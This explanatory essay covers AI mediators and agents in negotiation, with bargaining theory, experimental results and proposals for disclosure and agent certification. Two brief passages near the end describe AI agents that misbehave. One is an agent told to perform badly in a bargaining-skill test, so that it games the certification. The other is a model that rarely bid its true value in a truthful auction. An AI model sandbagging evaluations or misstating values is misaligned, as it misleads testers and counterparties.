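Rules that allow for lying don't avoid this limit. If both sides would misstate their values in a predictable way, a mediator could ask for their true values and make the same adjustments for them. The outcome would be the same, and neither side would have a reason to lie to the mediator. Any limit on honest procedures therefore applies to all procedures.

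In the standard example, each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Call the buyer's value minus the seller's the gap, g. Positive gaps have a probability density of 1 − g, so small ones are the most common. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain, counting pairs who don't trade as zero, would be

∫ g(1 − g) dg from 0 to 1 = 1/6

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the average gap in completed trades has to be at least 1/2, whatever the rules. If every worthwhile trade took place, it would be only 1/3, so some of the smallest trades have to go. When people trade only if the gap is at least t, the average gap in completed trades is t + (1 − t)/3, which reaches 1/2 at t = 1/4. The best feasible rules therefore produce a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is then

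∫ g(1 − g) dg from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

or about 84% of the possible 1/6. These rules lose 44% of the worthwhile trades, but only the least valuable ones.

A simple procedure does equally well in this example. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy, a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.3 asks for 0.45 and a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers about 0.42, so they miss a trade worth 0.2 to them in total. No AI mediator could do better on average than this equilibrium. An outsider could pay to make every worthwhile trade happen, but the subsidy would have to average at least 1/6 per negotiation, which is as much as all the trades are worth.

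An AI mediator can still be useful because real deals involve more than a price. It can suggest terms neither side had thought of, such as the noise limit. The theorem also doesn't apply when both sides already know a deal is worthwhile, because a mediator could then set a price that suits every possible buyer and seller.

### Improving a deal after both sides agree

Bringing in the mediator after the two sides have made a deal can encourage honesty. A buyer who needs a web address in time for a product launch will hide that deadline while negotiating the price, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once they have settled the price, the buyer can reveal the deadline more safely, and the seller may want a quick sale too.

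In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this with 344 people in the United States, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. Half of the pairs kept whatever deal they made. For the other half, an AI system built on GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately after the deal and wrote a new version, which took effect only if both accepted it.

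Of the 75 pairs who received a new version, 65 accepted it. The new versions added terms such as payment deadlines and help with the transfer. People in the mediated group rated their satisfaction with the final deal 5.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.9 in the other group, and rated their deals as fairer. Older negotiation software was much less successful at this stage. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs whose deal could be improved ended up with a better one, perhaps because they had to reopen the talks themselves.

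Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the interview, since the other group had nothing similar. The experiment also didn't measure what the new terms were worth. The mediator kept the original price in 73 of the 75 cases, so it almost never changed how well each side had done on price.

If one side had a much better agent in the original talks, splitting the gains from mediation equally preserves its advantage. When the company had a large bargaining edge, the town got $44 million and the company $76 million. If a mediator then adds $7 million in value and splits it equally, the town has $47.5 million and the company $79.5 million. Both are better off, but the gap is still $32 million.

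A mediator that divided the whole surplus equally would be fairer, but the company would probably refuse to use it. Each side would get $60 million of a $120 million deal, so the company would lose $16 million. It would agree only if it expected the mediator to raise the deal's value to at least $152 million. Strong parties therefore have good reason to reject a mediator that redistributes value unless it also adds enough to make up for their loss.

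A town with another serious buyer could insist on the fairer kind. A government could also require it for leases of public land, although the company might then build in another country.

### Who should run the mediator

The owner of a popular mediator would have some influence over every deal it handled. Myerson and Satterthwaite also show which rules would earn a broker the most money. In their standard example, the broker would allow a trade only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 1/2. The average gain would fall to 1/12, half of what is possible. The broker would keep half of that 1/12, leaving the buyer and seller with 1/24 between them, less than a third of what they could get by naming prices and trading at the midpoint. This assumes that they can't trade without the broker.

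A mediator's owner could also do harm without charging high fees, by learning its clients' negotiating limits or by tilting each proposal slightly towards whichever side was more likely to use the mediator again. An AI company would be an especially bad choice to run a mediator for talks about regulating AI companies.

Cryptography offers some protection. If the town's lowest acceptable payment is 20, its software can send 57 to one server and −37 to another. Neither server can work out the limit from its own number, and together they can do calculations with the two numbers without combining them. But the servers' operators could recover the limit by colluding, and this method suits numbers better than long conversations about what residents would accept.

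Secrecy also makes a mediator harder to question. Diplomats could test the assumptions behind MIT's model of seabed mining, but a town can't check a proposal that depends on what the company said in private. An outside auditor could run the mediator on invented cases, then run them again with the two sides' names and figures swapped. If the terms don't swap too, the mediator favours one side. This test would miss a bias against certain kinds of argument, such as giving noise less weight than money.

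### The same model for each side

If both sides have to use the same model, neither can gain an advantage by buying a better one. But in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues found that two copies of the same model can still divide the gains very unequally. They tested ten models, including some of this year's best. In one game, copies of the same model bargained over a price, and in some rounds each knew exactly what the deal was worth to the other.

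When GPT-5.1 agents could exchange only an offer and an answer, sellers got 97.3% of the surplus if they made the offer and 0.4% if they answered it. With six messages, their shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 agents split the surplus almost evenly with six messages, but Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7% when they went first and 17.4% when they went second.

A rule that both sides use the same model also needs to cover who goes first and how long they can talk. A platform could run each negotiation twice, with a different side starting each time, and take the midpoint of the two prices. For GPT-5.1 with two messages, that would give sellers about 49%.

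The choice of model matters too. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, some models favoured buyers and others favoured sellers, even when both sides used the same model. If a whole industry adopted one model, that choice could move money from its sellers to its buyers, or the reverse. When firms choose their own agents, such biases at least vary from deal to deal.

Making everyone reveal what they know can also backfire. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named a price. When Claude Opus 5.5 agents knew only how the others ranked, they achieved 94.6% of the possible gains. When they knew everyone's exact values, sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and the figure fell to 64.1%.

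Exact information was more useful in complicated trades. When two agents exchanged ten kinds of goods, exact information increased the gains for nine of the ten models. A mediator with full information also came close to the maximum, but agents who bargained directly over the same goods did better with rough information than with exact figures. So it may be best to give exact figures to a mediator and only rough ones to the other side. However, the mediator in this research had the true values, and real parties can lie about theirs.

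### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Giving everyone the same model doesn't guarantee equal help, because people decide how much to rely on it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied this with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move that the player could change. A coach commented on the player's own plan. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it. Players could also choose to play without the AI on any turn.

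| Help available | Change in the group's share of the possible gains | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 19% |

The other 21% preferred no AI. The comparison group was 216 people who had played without AI in the earlier chip-trading study by Qian and colleagues and captured 53.7% of the possible gains. Only the delegate's effect was large enough to suggest a real improvement, and even that could be chance after allowing for the three comparisons.

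The adviser seems to have helped less because people did not always follow its advice. Players who asked it for an offer changed the suggestion 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30% of those who consulted the coach changed their offer afterwards. Time pressure probably contributed, since the AI took more than 10 seconds to answer and each turn lasted only 60 seconds.

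Players who never used the delegate to make offers didn't seem to suffer from other people's use of it. They each captured 21.8% of the possible gains, compared with 17.9% for people in games without AI and 20.1% for those who used the delegate. Better offers from the AI may have benefited everyone, but skilled players may have been more likely to play unaided. Everyone in a game had access to the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only one side has it.

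Zhu and colleagues suggest a useful compromise for diplomats, who are unlikely to give up control. The agent prepares an offer and sends it after a set time unless its user objects. This could preserve more of the AI's good ideas than using it only as an adviser, but not if the user feels obliged to check every offer.

### Disclosing who uses AI

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents should state their purpose and whom they represent, and that platforms should disclose how they treat agents. A stricter rule could require each side to name its model. In Anthropic's office market, people with weaker agents didn't notice that they were getting worse deals, so a warning that the other side had a stronger model could have helped them.

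But disclosing that a negotiator is an AI can disadvantage the person it represents. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three. At least two players had to agree, and the points lost value every second. The researchers labelled each player "Human" or "AI" on the other players' screens, but every player was human, so any difference in their results came from the labels.

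In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 per round and those labelled Human earned £0.879, so the AI label cut earnings by about 18%. When players labelled Human faced one opponent with each label, they offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI" at the start of a round. Players labelled Human joined a deal in 88.2% of rounds, and players labelled AI in 83.5%, but most of the earnings gap came from players labelled AI getting less in the deals they joined.

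Some groups learned that an AI player might be making decisions for a real person. This hardly changed the penalty, which was £0.148 per round, compared with £0.160 when the AI supposedly acted for itself. The penalty did not clearly fade over ten rounds. It could differ in other countries, or between parties who have dealt with each other for years.

An AI label could therefore hurt the people it is meant to protect. If citizens rely on free baseline agents while large firms can afford to send people, only the citizens face the penalty. Naming the exact model creates another problem, because a large firm could then practise negotiating against it.

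One answer is to disclose the model only to the platform or mediator, which could warn a user about a serious mismatch without telling the other side. This wouldn't remove the penalty altogether, because people would still need to know they were dealing with some kind of AI if the law required it.

### Matching agents of similar ability

A platform could also match agents by bargaining skill, as chess tournaments group players by rating. An independent tester would have each agent bargain hundreds of times, as both buyer and seller, and record its average share of the surplus. The agent would carry a signed certificate with its score. If two scores were too far apart, the platform could lend the weaker side a better agent.

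Part of the technology already exists. Google announced A2A, a standard for communication between agents, in April 2025. Each agent has an "Agent Card" that lists its capabilities, and newer cards can carry a signature to prevent impersonation. But Albayaydh and Zhao point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) that the standard does nothing to make negotiations efficient or resistant to manipulation. They built software that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before passing it on. In tests with two models, this made results more consistent.

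A bargaining certificate would be much harder to enforce than a rule about turn-taking. A firm could tell its agent to do badly in the test, or replace the model afterwards. An agent's instructions and private data also affect its results, so the tester would have to examine the whole system and repeat the test whenever the firm changed it. Even then, the firm could have a stronger model write instructions for the certified one.

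Matching also works only when there are other parties to choose from. A shopper can choose among many sellers, but a town with one interested company can't switch to a company with a weaker agent. Lending the town a better agent would be more practical than limiting the company's agent, and limiting it might also reduce the value of the deal.

### Honest agents and people who bluff

AI agents may not be honest even when the rules reward honesty. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in a sealed auction where no bidder could do better than to bid what the item was worth to them. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one trial, although its bids were usually close.

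If a platform managed to make agents honest, they could lose to people who bluff. Suppose the company's human negotiator falsely claims that another town has offered similar land for $5 million less. The town's agent can ask for proof, but it may not get any, and it can't invent a rival buyer in return. It can refuse to reveal the lowest price the town would accept. But if the agent usually says when it has reached that price, the company can guess from a refusal that the town would accept less.

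The other side could believe a certified honest agent, whereas it might suspect a human negotiator of bluffing. If the town really had a second buyer, its agent might get a better offer just by saying so. The certificate would not help a town without a second buyer.

Negotiators can protect themselves against some bluffs by writing factual claims into the contract, with damages if they turn out to be false. This works for a claim about a rival offer, because others can check whether the offer exists, but not for a claim about the lowest price someone would accept, which nobody else can check.
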